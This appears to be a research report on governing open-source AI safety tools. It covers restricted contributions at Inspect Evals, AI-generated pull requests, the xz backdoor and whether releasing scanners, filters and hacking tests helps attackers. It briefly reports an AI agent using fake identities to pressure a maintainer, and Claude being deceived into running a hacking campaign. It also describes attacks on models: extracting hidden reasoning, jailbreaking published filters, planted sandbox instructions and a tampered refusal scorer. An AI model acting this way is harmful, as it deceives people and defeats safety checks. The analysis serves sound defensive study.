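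One conflict was between stability and ease of use. An evaluation should give the same result next year as it does today, so its author has good reason to fix the exact versions of the outside software it uses. But all the evaluations in the package had to share the same versions. The project could have run each evaluation in its own container, but judged that containers were still less convenient for users and developers.

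The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. Users want reliable tests, and the maintainers knew of no easy way to guarantee reliability without thorough checks. Requiring those checks for every submission would discourage authors and create more work than the maintainers could handle.

Since 8 May, developers of new evaluations have kept the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals has published a register listing where to find it. Evaluations already in the package stayed there. Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, had made a similar change after its shared repository grew too large.

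The register handles the first conflict better than the second. Users install each listed evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another. But most of the quality checks no longer block a submission. Instead, Inspect Evals plans to show users each evaluation's results on these checks and let them decide how much weight to give the results. Some users already distrusted the tests enough to repeat the checks themselves, and the register may leave them with more of that work.

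### How a listing works

An author lists an evaluation by submitting a short file with a description and the location of the code. The file must include a 40-character identifier for one exact version of the code. If the author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, later changes the code, the listing still points to the earlier version. Updating the listing requires a new submission, and the project notifies the evaluation's listed maintainers before accepting it.

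According to the user guide from Inspect Evals, software first checks that the file has the right format, the repository is public, the stated version exists and the name isn't already taken. Nobody can waive these checks. If the entry is new or points to different code, Anthropic's Claude then reads the code and checks that:

- the evaluation exists where the file says it does, and has the parts it needs to run;
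- the description matches what the code does;
- the code doesn't mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords or keys, run arbitrary commands, or run a model's code outside a sandbox.

A maintainer can overrule Claude, and an author who thinks it has made a mistake can appeal.

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be a bad test. The chemistry scorer that recognised "C" but not "(C)" would run properly and match its description. The project still publishes guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors don't have to follow them to be listed.

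### Approved contributors only

Even with the register, outsiders could initially repair the older evaluations. The contribution guide that Inspect Evals updated for the May change still welcomed bug fixes. By 25 September, the date of the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) package page, the project accepted pull requests only from "pre-approved contributors". Everyone else can still report a fault and include logs, which the maintainers use to judge its severity and cause.

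The package page doesn't give a reason for the restriction or explain how a contributor gets approval. AI-written code is a possible reason, since many other projects have complained about it, but the May guide encouraged contributors to use coding agents. Without an explanation from the maintainers, we can't tell from other projects' experience why this one changed its rule.

The restriction may not cover new listings, which the package page invites people to add. The user guide tells authors to submit a pull request, but the project's explanation of the register says they can open an issue instead. People without approval can therefore probably still publicise a new evaluation, although they can't directly fix existing ones.

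### Five minutes to write, just as long to review

Coding agents are AI systems that can read a repository, change several files and open a pull request. They make code much quicker to write but don't speed up review as much. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion among contributors to the programming language Mojo, one contributor estimated that a small feature had taken five minutes with AI and would have taken about an hour by hand. The contributor argued that AI didn't add to the maintainers' work, because they would have had to review the feature either way.

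That is true of a single pull request, but people who save time can submit more of them. Suppose someone has three free hours, and each pull request takes a maintainer 20 minutes to review. Working by hand, the contributor can submit three, which take an hour to review. With an agent, they could submit 36 in the same time, which would take 12 hours to review. The imbalance could be larger at Inspect Evals, where a reviewer may have to read logs and run the test again.

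Maintainers can also no longer reliably judge a contributor's effort by how careful and detailed a pull request is. That effort used to make it reasonable to spend time on a reply. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, says in its policy that language models are good at imitating high-effort contributors, so maintainers feel pressure to give more feedback than the submitter's effort warrants.

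Some disputed contributions come from a project's own members. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request that a member of Node.js's technical committee generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project. A rule against outside contributions would not have prevented this dispute.

### How many unwanted pull requests are there?

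*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the number of pull requests 294 repositories received after developers began using AI tools with a statistical forecast of the number they would have received otherwise. Together, the repositories received about 520 more a week than forecast, or roughly 27,000 over a year. That averages fewer than two extra pull requests a week per repository, which a busy project could probably handle if they were good.

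People who contributed only once opened 5.84% more pull requests than forecast, but the share that maintainers accepted was 18.18% lower than forecast. If maintainers would otherwise have accepted 50 in every 100, for example, they accepted about 41. The drop could mean that the code got worse, but maintainers may also have become more suspicious of strangers or had less time for them.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly labelled as "slop", a term for low-value AI-generated material, or something similar. They found 1,786 in 76 of the repositories. The monthly total stayed at five or below until the late summer of 2025, then rose to 62 in January 2026 and 335 in July. Part of the growth may be due to the word "slop" becoming fashionable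 over the same period.

The search missed any project that rejected such work without using one of these labels, so 76 is a minimum. Half of the affected repositories had four or fewer cases, while two accounted for 42% of the total. One of the two was Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models, with 454.

Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786 labelled pull requests. They mostly apply the label to things they are about to reject, so this rate can't be used to judge AI-written code in general. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The typical one added only 33 lines. Raskin and colleagues write that most were closed without a reason, but their table counts 439 such cases, about a quarter. The reasons maintainers gave included breaking the project's AI policy (141 cases), changes that made no sense (122) and looking AI-generated (117).

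Maintainers can use AI to help with reviews, as Inspect Evals does, but this may attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Pull requests and review work initially rose sharply. People's contributions later declined, while those from automated accounts stayed high. Reviews of people's code became faster, but the automated accounts' code took longer to review and accept. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules, for example to carry out routine updates. AI agents submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study can't show what happens when coding agents flood a project.

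### What do the new policies ask for?

Rules on AI-written contributions were still rare in early 2026. Yang and colleagues started with the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, removed those that weren't software, and found 37 projects with explicit rules. They found 30 more by following links between policies. Some of the 67 projects banned AI-written contributions, some allowed them under certain conditions, and others relied on the quality standards they applied to all code.

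| Policy | Example | How it helps maintainers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Linebender | Shows which changes may need a closer look | Depends on honesty and doesn't improve the code |
| Human review before submission | Inspect Evals | Moves some checking to the contributor | Maintainers can't easily verify it |
| A complete ban | Click, a Python library | Gives a simple reason to reject a change | Rules out good work, and AI use is hard to prove |
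| Vouching | Ghostty, a terminal program | Limits submissions to people somebody trusts | Keeps out capable strangers |
| Closure to unsolicited code | tldraw, a drawing tool | Removes most of the queue | Loses useful fixes |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt. *Three Open-Source Governance Orientations for Managing AI-Generated Contribution Volume* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's guide, reports that it was also the most common approach among the 67 projects. But in the sample collected by Raskin and colleagues, only 13.9% of contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so when asked. Maintainers had already marked these contributions as slop, so people who do better work may disclose it more often. Even with disclosure, reviewers have the same code to check. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that a project also has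 to specify what evidence a contributor must provide and what would block a change.

Beyond disclosure, Inspect Evals requires a person to review and test AI-written code before submitting it. A pull request opened by an agent must stay a draft until that person has read it. The project also encourages people to have agents keep a file of uncertainties, which gives the human reviewer a place to start.

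Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. The maintainers accept AI-written code and documentation if it is good enough, but they don't want to talk to an unlabelled AI. An agent may write the pull request's initial description and answer comments from the project's automated reviewer. In return, the maintainers promise to label their own AI-generated comments.

This rule seems sensible because a reviewer who asks why a scorer ignores partial answers needs to know whether the contributor understands the test, and a model can write a fluent explanation for someone who doesn't. The contributor could still copy one from a chatbot, so the rule mostly helps with people who intend to follow it. Wondrasek reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has a stricter rule that also requires people to write code comments and documentation themselves.

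Vouching and closure depend much less on contributors' honesty. At Ghostty, a newcomer needs an endorsement from a trusted contributor before submitting code. People without one can publish a patch elsewhere and ask a trusted contributor to adopt it. tldraw automatically closes all unsolicited pull requests, a policy it adopted after receiving some for bugs that didn't exist. Inspect Evals' rule resembles vouching if newcomers can realistically gain approval, and closure if they can't.

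By contrast, the LM Evaluation Harness, another tool for testing language models, still welcomed outside pull requests in June 2026, according to its contribution guide. First-time contributors had to sign a licence agreement, which sets the legal terms for their code but doesn't assess its quality.

### Are the beginners' tasks disappearing?

Projects have traditionally set aside small jobs for newcomers, such as correcting documentation. These jobs were often worth less than the time it took to review them, but they taught newcomers how the project worked, and a newcomer might become a regular contributor. An AI agent can do many of these jobs in minutes, and the person using it may learn nothing about the project.

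In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes receiving three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in his project's comments. Claude had written the corrections for a person with no apparent earlier interest in the project. They were accurate and harmless, but Neil closed all three without comment. He suspected that the contributor wanted to improve their GitHub profile, and he didn't want to reward people for using AI to fix typos. He concedes that this may have been unreasonable. He might also have closed pull requests from a beginner who had found the same mistakes by reading the code.

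The Mojo discussion shows what a newcomer can miss by delegating work to an AI agent. The feature that took five minutes was a pair of functions for capitalising text. The AI's version worked only for basic English letters, although Mojo's text can contain any of the world's alphabets, whose rules for capitals are complicated and change over time. Another contributor pointed out that someone writing the functions by hand would probably have looked at how Mojo converts text to upper case and found the problem. The first contributor replied that better instructions could have made the agent look too. That might improve the code, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the contributor anything.

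Some projects now restrict AI use on beginners' tasks. LLVM, a collection of tools for building programming languages, bans AI on issues it has marked as good for newcomers, according to Wondrasek. Raskin and colleagues cite a pull request that Transformers rejected because its policy doesn't allow AI-generated code in a person's first contribution. These projects treat the tasks partly as training, which explains why they would reject a correct fix. The rules are hard to enforce, though, and a newcomer who uses AI at work may find them odd.

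None of these studies follows newcomers for long enough to show whether fewer of them become regular contributors. Agents could also help some people make a first contribution they wouldn't have attempted alone. The risk is probably smaller for evaluation projects in one respect, since they never had many easy tasks. Reading transcripts to find out why a model failed could be better training than fixing typos, and Inspect Evals still accepts transcript analysis from anyone who uploads logs.

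### When the contributor is hostile

*Pull requests*, a contribution guide that requires people to discuss a change before writing it, mentions both AI slop and a growing number of attacks on open-source projects. Bad code from a careless contributor takes up reviewers' time, but they can usually spot it. An attacker, though, may spend months sending good code to gain their trust.

Lasse Collin was largely alone in maintaining xz, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. During 2022, several other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released two versions that contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

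Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in what looked like test files. The script that activated it was in the downloadable packages but missing from the public repository, where other developers were most likely to look. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. By then the affected versions had reached only a few, mostly experimental, releases of Linux.

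A list of approved contributors would not have stopped Jia Tan, who would have earned a place on it. METR requires contributors to its evaluation tool, Hawk, to sign every change with a cryptographic key. Signing makes it harder to impersonate a contributor, but it doesn't show what a real contributor intends. Jia Tan signed releases too. Other maintainers, like Collin, work alone with a long queue. When Bryce Meyer handed TransformerLens to a former colleague, he chose from a small circle, but at least he knew who the new maintainer was.

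AI could make such a campaign easier, because one person could run many convincing accounts. According to an August 2026 report, an AI agent in a UK test used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected its code.

A compromised evaluation tool could send users' model-access keys to an attacker. The package page for Inspect Evals, for example, suggests that users keep these keys in a file that the software reads. A compromised tool could also copy private test questions or transcripts from an unreleased model. If it weakened the sandbox, code written by the model under test could reach the tester's machine.

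Falsified results might be harder to notice. Suppose a model complies with 40 of 500 dangerous requests, or 8%. If an attacker changes the scorer to count a quarter of those answers as refusals, the reported rate falls to 6%. This two-point drop is within the five-point difference that Inspect Evals tolerates between a result and the published one. A reader of the transcripts could find the ten misclassified answers, but only by checking answers that the scorer had marked as safe.

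The register creates a further risk because people download and run code from repositories that Inspect Evals doesn't control. Pinning the exact version protects them from later changes to the evaluation, but not from a compromised version of another package it installs, unless the author has pinned that version too. Claude's security check should catch crude attacks, but a determined attacker may put a lot of effort into looking ordinary, as happened with xz.

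### Is restriction worth the cost?

The most direct effect of restricting pull requests is to protect reviewers' time. Inspect Evals maintainers were already struggling to respond promptly in 2025. If they spend less time explaining what is wrong with strangers' code, they can spend more time finding tests that give wrong results. A log that shows a fault may also be more useful to them than a four-line fix, because they may not have seen the fault but can write the fix themselves, perhaps with an agent.

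The security benefit of restricting contributions is smaller. Fewer people can submit malicious code, but an approved contributor's account becomes more valuable to an attacker, and reviewers may check that person's work less carefully. Projects would do more to prevent another attack like Jia Tan's on XZ Utils by carefully reviewing approved contributors' work and publishing releases that others can compare with the public code than by restricting contributions.

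The restriction probably makes recruitment harder. Arcadia Impact's senior engineer on the project began as a volunteer, and a stranger with his skills would now need approval before submitting any code. The project could reduce this problem by publishing criteria for approval, for example that anyone who has submitted three useful reports will be approved. It could then count how many people gained approval each year.

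Outsiders can still read the code, which matters because Freund found the xz backdoor without being an xz developer. But they depend more on the maintainers to act on what they find. The request for logs is also awkward for some of the best-informed users, such as companies and governments testing unreleased models. They may be unable to upload their transcripts, especially if these contain dangerous material, and would then have to reproduce the fault on a public model.

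The loss of legitimacy is harder to measure. Governments and companies use these tests to make claims about AI systems, and outsiders have more reason to accept the results if they can challenge the scoring. They can still raise an issue or publish a corrected fork, but if the maintainers reject a report, a critic without approval to contribute can't submit a working correction as a pull request. Publicly explaining each rejection would help, and it would take less time than reviewing code from everyone.

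The case for restriction is stronger at Inspect Evals than at a project such as TransformerLens. At Inspect Evals, a small change to an evaluation can require an expensive new run, and outsiders can give the maintainers much of what they need in a bug report. TransformerLens's maintainers need outsiders to write adapters for new models, and the project would lose much of the benefit of its redesign if they accepted code only from people they already knew.

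## How could releasing safety tools help malicious users, and when would that outweigh the benefit?

A list of approved contributors controls who can change a safety tool, but anyone can download and run it, including people who want to do harm. What they gain depends on the kind of tool.

### What a misuser gets from each tool

Companies use scanners such as garak to find weaknesses to fix in their chatbots, but a malicious user can run the same scan to learn which attacks work. The user has to pay for the queries, and the company may notice thousands of hostile prompts from one account and close it. These obstacles disappear if the model's weights are public, because the user can scan a private copy.

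Once a safety filter is public, the people it is meant to stop can study it. In late October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that read a written policy and judge whether a text breaks it. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* that an attacker with the weights can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until some get through. Prompts found this way sometimes work on closed models too. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that the release would help attackers as well as defenders.

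Other filtering software reveals less. Each platform writes its own rules for ROOST's Osprey to run, so Bertucio argues that Osprey's code doesn't reveal a platform's signals or how the platform makes decisions. Hash-matching tools, which compare uploads with known harmful files, are a harder case. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) advises services to consider how far public access to such a tool's inner workings would help people evade it.

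A dataset of dangerous questions can teach a malicious user something even without the answers, because a good question shows which step experts find difficult. The grading notes may teach more, since they must describe a correct answer. Tests of hacking skill often include a vulnerable program to attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) describes a test of whether models refuse harmful hacking requests but still help with legitimate security work. The paper acknowledges that attackers could use the test to learn where a model's refusals begin, try ways around them, or practise, though it considers this unlikely.

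An interpretability library could help somebody find and disable the parts of a model that make it refuse requests. But using the library requires access to the model's weights, and NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report, points out that people with that access can already remove safety features. The library mostly makes removing them more convenient.

Interpretability research could also do harm indirectly, if a better understanding of models helps people build more powerful ones. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that safety researchers worried about H3, a new language model design, because they saw it as an advance that came from interpretability work. This started a debate about whether to publish such work. Some researchers would share the most powerful findings only within a trusted circle, while others would publish nearly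 everything because they think safety depends on understanding models. The participant didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much either way.

That debate was about research findings. A library such as TransformerLens doesn't explain how to build a better model, but it speeds up the work of anyone trying to find out. The risk probably grows as interpretability improves, because an insight that makes models easier to control may also make them easier to improve.

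Someone trying to make a model better at something harmful can use an evaluation framework to score it, adjust the model, run the test again and keep the changes that raise the score. Abbas and colleagues, who call evaluation tools "inherently dual-use", say they reduce this risk at Inspect Evals by focusing on evaluations relevant to safety and working closely with AI safety organisations. These measures affect which tests they publish and who helps to build them, but not who downloads them. The focus on safety may even make the collection more useful to malicious users, because they will learn more from a hacking test than from a school arithmetic test.

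### Who favours release, and who favours restraint?

Supporters of release often cite the history of computer security. Cable and Black, who both worked on open-source security at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, write in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* that security specialists generally agree that open tools help defenders more than attackers, who can often get tools anyway. François and colleagues quote Cable and Black to apply this view to AI, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence, and neither measures the effect.

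François and colleagues add that openness lets outsiders check safety claims and many groups work on solutions. Their project grew out of a 2023 open letter, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

ROOST says that commercial safety tools are often too expensive for small platforms, or available only after a long approval process. It also says that openness is taboo among people who work on online safety, because they fear that attackers will learn to get around their protections. But a small forum that can't afford a secret filter may have no filter at all unless it uses a public one.

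Researchers who build AI hacking agents have made different choices about whether to publish the details. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) published their hacking test and the agents they ran on it. They compare their work to Metasploit, an open tool that both attackers and defenders use, and argue that publication lets others check their results and gives governments evidence for regulation. They concede that publication may also speed up the development of stronger hacking agents, and mention other researchers who withheld the details of similar work.

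Part of their reasoning is now out of date. In 2024 they could say that the danger was limited because agents failed at difficult tasks, but by June 2026 *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) was describing real attacks carried out with the help of AI agents.

Some people accept Krueger's concern about filters but still favour release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that sharing defences may cause short-term pain but makes them robust in the long term. That long-term gain depends on how quickly people find and fix the defences' weaknesses.

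### When does publication favour attackers?

The most detailed argument for caution is in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2. It focuses on research papers and examines whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it.

How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded intelligence agency may not need the help, and someone who can't understand the paper won't benefit from it.

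Publication helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can spread easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it.

In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in one building after another.

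Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks, because the weakness it exploits is hard to fix. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be updated like software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion doesn't account for benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

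Most of this reasoning also applies to tools, but using a tool takes less skill than using a paper. Someone reading a paper has to turn its method into a program, while someone using a scanner only has to install and run it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that code helps weaker attackers most, because stronger ones could rebuild it from the paper.

How easily a weakness can be fixed depends on where the model runs. A company can update a chatbot on its own servers for every user at once, so the chatbot's weaknesses are more like software flaws that can be patched. Nobody can force an update on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Releasing a scanner that finds such weaknesses may therefore do more good than harm for a hosted model, but more harm than good for an open-weight one.

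Filters need repeated updates to stay effective. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a system that both writes fake news articles and detects them. When its developers discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector performed better after training on many of these new examples. An attacker with a copy of a filter can likewise discard whatever it catches before sending anything. The long-term benefit that Mavroudis describes therefore requires somebody to keep retraining the filter and platforms to install each new version.

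### What does a release add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They were writing about models with public weights, but the steps also work for a scanner:

1. **Identify the threat.** Amateurs might want a company's chatbot to write malicious code.
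2. **Describe the existing risk.** They can already copy tricks from internet forums.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The company can look for suspicious accounts and close them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The scanner might find in an evening what would take an amateur weeks, but somebody would have to test this.
5. **Consider how easily defenders could respond.** The company can run the scanner first and repair what it finds.
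6. **State the uncertainties.** Nobody may know how many amateurs would bother.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six had left steps in their analysis incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because amateurs could use adapted models to create images of specific people and defences were weak.

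The first finding depended on the models of early 2024 and on an assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so a project can't rely on it indefinitely. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow, and asks developers to test again after any material change, such as in what a model can do with tools. A scanner's code might stay the same while its users move from chatbots to agents that can send email and spend money.

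Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can't take back published weights, and the same is true of code. But a scanner does nothing without a model to scan, so it is best compared with other tools that people could run on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release something, because it doesn't weigh the benefits.

### A worked example

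Suppose a new scanner exposes a weakness in a popular chatbot and 100 people would misuse the scanner. Ninety of them already have an equally good tool. Anyone who can exploit the weakness does £1,000 of harm a month.

If the scanner stays private, nobody repairs the weakness for a year, and the 90 keep exploiting it the whole time. If the developers release the scanner, the other ten start exploiting the weakness too, but the company also finds it and repairs it after three months.

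- Harm added: 10 people × 3 months × £1,000 = £30,000
- Harm prevented: 90 people × 9 months × £1,000 = £810,000

Release is clearly better in this case. The result depends on what share of misusers have a substitute and how long the repair takes.

| Share with a substitute | Time to repair | Harm added | Harm prevented | Effect of release over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 months | £30,000 | £810,000 | £780,000 less harm |
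| 90% | 11 months | £110,000 | £90,000 | £20,000 more harm |
| 90% | No repair | £120,000 | £0 | £120,000 more harm |
| 50% | 3 months | £150,000 | £450,000 | £300,000 less harm |
| 50% | 9 months | £450,000 | £150,000 | £300,000 more harm |
| 10% | 1 month | £90,000 | £110,000 | £20,000 less harm |
| 10% | 3 months | £270,000 | £90,000 | £180,000 more harm |

If s is the share of misusers who have a substitute and t is the number of months before the repair, the net benefit is £100,000 × (12s − t). Release reduces harm only if t is less than 12s. The company has almost 11 months to make the repair if 90% of misusers have a substitute, six months if half do, and about five weeks if 10% do.

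The main reason to release the scanner is that the resulting repair also stops the 90 people who already have a substitute. If no repair follows, the release adds little harm because those people already have tools, but it has no security benefit to outweigh that harm.

The example assumes that the substitutes are exactly as good as the scanner, which is unlikely. If the 90 could do 20% more harm with the scanner, they would add £18,000 of harm a month, compared with £10,000 from the ten newcomers. The deadline for repair would fall from almost 11 months to about nine. A project that counts only newcomers may therefore miss most of the added harm.

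An average can also be misleading when one person is very dangerous. If one of the ten newcomers could do £1 million of damage before the repair, release would do more harm than good even if the company repaired the weakness after three months. And if the company would have found the weakness itself after four months, releasing the scanner would prevent only £90,000 of harm instead of £810,000.

Some safety tools, such as a set of dangerous chemistry questions, don't expose a flaw that a company can fix in three months, so the benefit of publishing them has to come from better measurement of models. Developers of hacking tests can avoid much of the problem by waiting until flaws are fixed before they publish, though people who haven't updated their software are still exposed. *CyberGym-E2E* includes only flaws that were already public and fixed. *MobileCybench* (2026) found 23 new flaws in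 the apps it used, reported them all to the apps' maintainers and described only those that had since become public.

### "Attackers have it already"

This reply is often true of the most capable attackers. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that his group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He concluded that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so publishing filters that stop less determined people is useful.

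A skilled attacker can use a published safety filter to find a way past it and share the method with people who couldn't have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the strongest attackers, and count sharing between attackers as a separate factor.

The argument that similar work is already public also becomes easier to make with each release. In 2024, *Cybench* argued that its added risk was minimal partly for this reason. *HackWorld* (2025), another hacking test, pointed to earlier frameworks and called itself "a natural progression rather than a novel risk". *MobileCybench* follows the decision to release Cybench and another test, BountyBench. Each of these decisions may be right, but the fact that a tool was released doesn't show that releasing it was right.

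In the worked example, the 90 people who have a substitute may have it because of previous releases. Suppose only ten people had a good tool at first and nine projects each equipped ten more. The ninth project could truthfully say that 90% of misusers already had an equally good tool, although the nine releases together had helped 90 people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that, for AI models, many small additions could add up to a substantial risk.

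Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers ignore the possibility that someone else will publish the same thing, and choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that AI developers say whether they are comparing a new model with the latest models or with the world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023.

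The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed comparison could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the ninth project stays private, it denies defenders its tool without undoing the previous eight releases. It should therefore estimate its own effect against the tools available today. But those overseeing the whole field, such as a government or a major funder, need the fixed comparison, because only that shows what all the releases have added.

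### "Secrecy does not last"

When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students built and published their own. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

Even a short delay can be useful, though, if defenders use it to repair the weakness. In the worked example, keeping the scanner private until the company has finished the repair would keep the ten newcomers out, even if the scanner leaked the next day. If nobody is working on a repair, secrecy only postpones the harm. Waiting also keeps both options open, because a project can't withdraw a tool after publishing it.

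Some safety tools are easier to keep secret than others. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that software flaws are hard to hide and that publicity prompts programmers to fix them, whereas an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it has laid its mines. A filter on a public chatbot resembles Swire's software example, since attackers can keep testing it until they find a gap. Test questions that never leave one laboratory are more like the locations of the mines, because they are easier to hide.

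### "Defenders need it more"

There is a good argument for releasing safety tools that mainly serve small organisations. Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies to discover many defensive ideas on their own, so publication may add little for them. A small forum can't train its own filter, and Nolan quotes Mavroudis making much the same point about small businesses.

But small organisations may be slow to install updates. If a forum runs a public filter with the default settings for two years, a determined attacker has plenty of time to study an identical copy. The filter may still stop careless abusers, who could well cause most of the forum's abuse. ROOST's case for release is therefore stronger for everyday abuse than for carefully planned attacks.

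Defenders also have to act on a tool's findings. A thousand companies might download a scanner and repair nothing, while ten attackers use the same findings. To show that a release helps defenders more than attackers, a project would need to know how many weaknesses companies repaired because of it, how long the repairs took and whether the companies would have found the weaknesses anyway. The consensus that Cable and Black describe comes from a field where repairs are often quick and easy to distribute, so it is better evidence for scanners of hosted models than for filters that need constant retraining or datasets that nobody can repair.

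## What evidence is there that malicious users benefit?

The worked example assumed that 100 people would misuse a new scanner, but nobody knows the real figure for any AI safety tool. The best evidence would be a case in which an investigator identified the attacker, the tool and the harm, and explained why the attacker couldn't have managed without the tool. Cases involving ordinary hacking tools are less direct evidence, because they only show what attackers do with similar software. Counts of downloads or modified models are weaker still, because they show what people could use and not what they did with it.

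### Have attackers used AI safety tools?

A web search found no case of attackers using garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names no AI safety tool, and neither do the cyber, biology, fraud and model-copying cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But Anthropic sees only how people use its own model, Claude, so its reports can't rule out cases that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or government investigators may have found.

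Some of Anthropic's cases come close to showing that malicious users benefit from open-source safety tools. One AI developer wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal it. Most failed, and the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A scanner such as garak works in much the same way, but Anthropic doesn't identify the software behind these requests, and the developer could easily have written its own.

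In another case, a service gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The developers used a more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse, and they tested this setup with prompts Claude normally rejects. A public test of refusals might have saved them some work, but they had less need for other people's code because Claude wrote much of theirs.

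According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu used public collections of software flaws to build hacking challenges, then had a leading American model solve them. This is similar to what people fear will happen with published hacking tests, which is that others will use them to train more dangerous models. However, Anthropic doesn't say that the collections came from AI safety projects.

Attackers have also targeted evaluation software. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, causing it to expose the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The same person used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. The sandbox attack shows that running evaluations can be risky, but not that evaluation tools help attackers.

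### Why a case would be hard to find

Someone who runs garak on a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no record that anyone else can see. If the model is on a company's servers, the company receives the prompts but not necessarily the name of the program that sent them, and a customer testing her own chatbot may send the same prompts. An attacker can also run one scan and share the prompts that work, so that the people who do the harm never use the tool themselves.

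Published reports are also selective. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so its reports may leave out people who ran a standard scanner.

The absence of published cases is therefore better evidence against widespread misuse than against occasional misuse. Suppose investigators had a 1% chance of recognising and publishing any given case. With 100 cases, there would still be a 37% chance that none had been published (0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 the chance would be below 1%. The 1% rate is only a guess, and a lower rate would make the absence even less informative.

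Anthropic has summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it still has the prompts from those accounts, it could search them for the prompts that public scanners send by default. A match would suggest that somebody had used a scanner, though the same prompts may also circulate on forums.

### Attackers do use ordinary security tools

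The evidence is much better for penetration testing software, which is used to attack a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic says the group relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", including network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases.

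The group's own contribution was mainly software that let Claude operate these tools. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, and writing and testing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This story was believable partly because such firms use the same tools.

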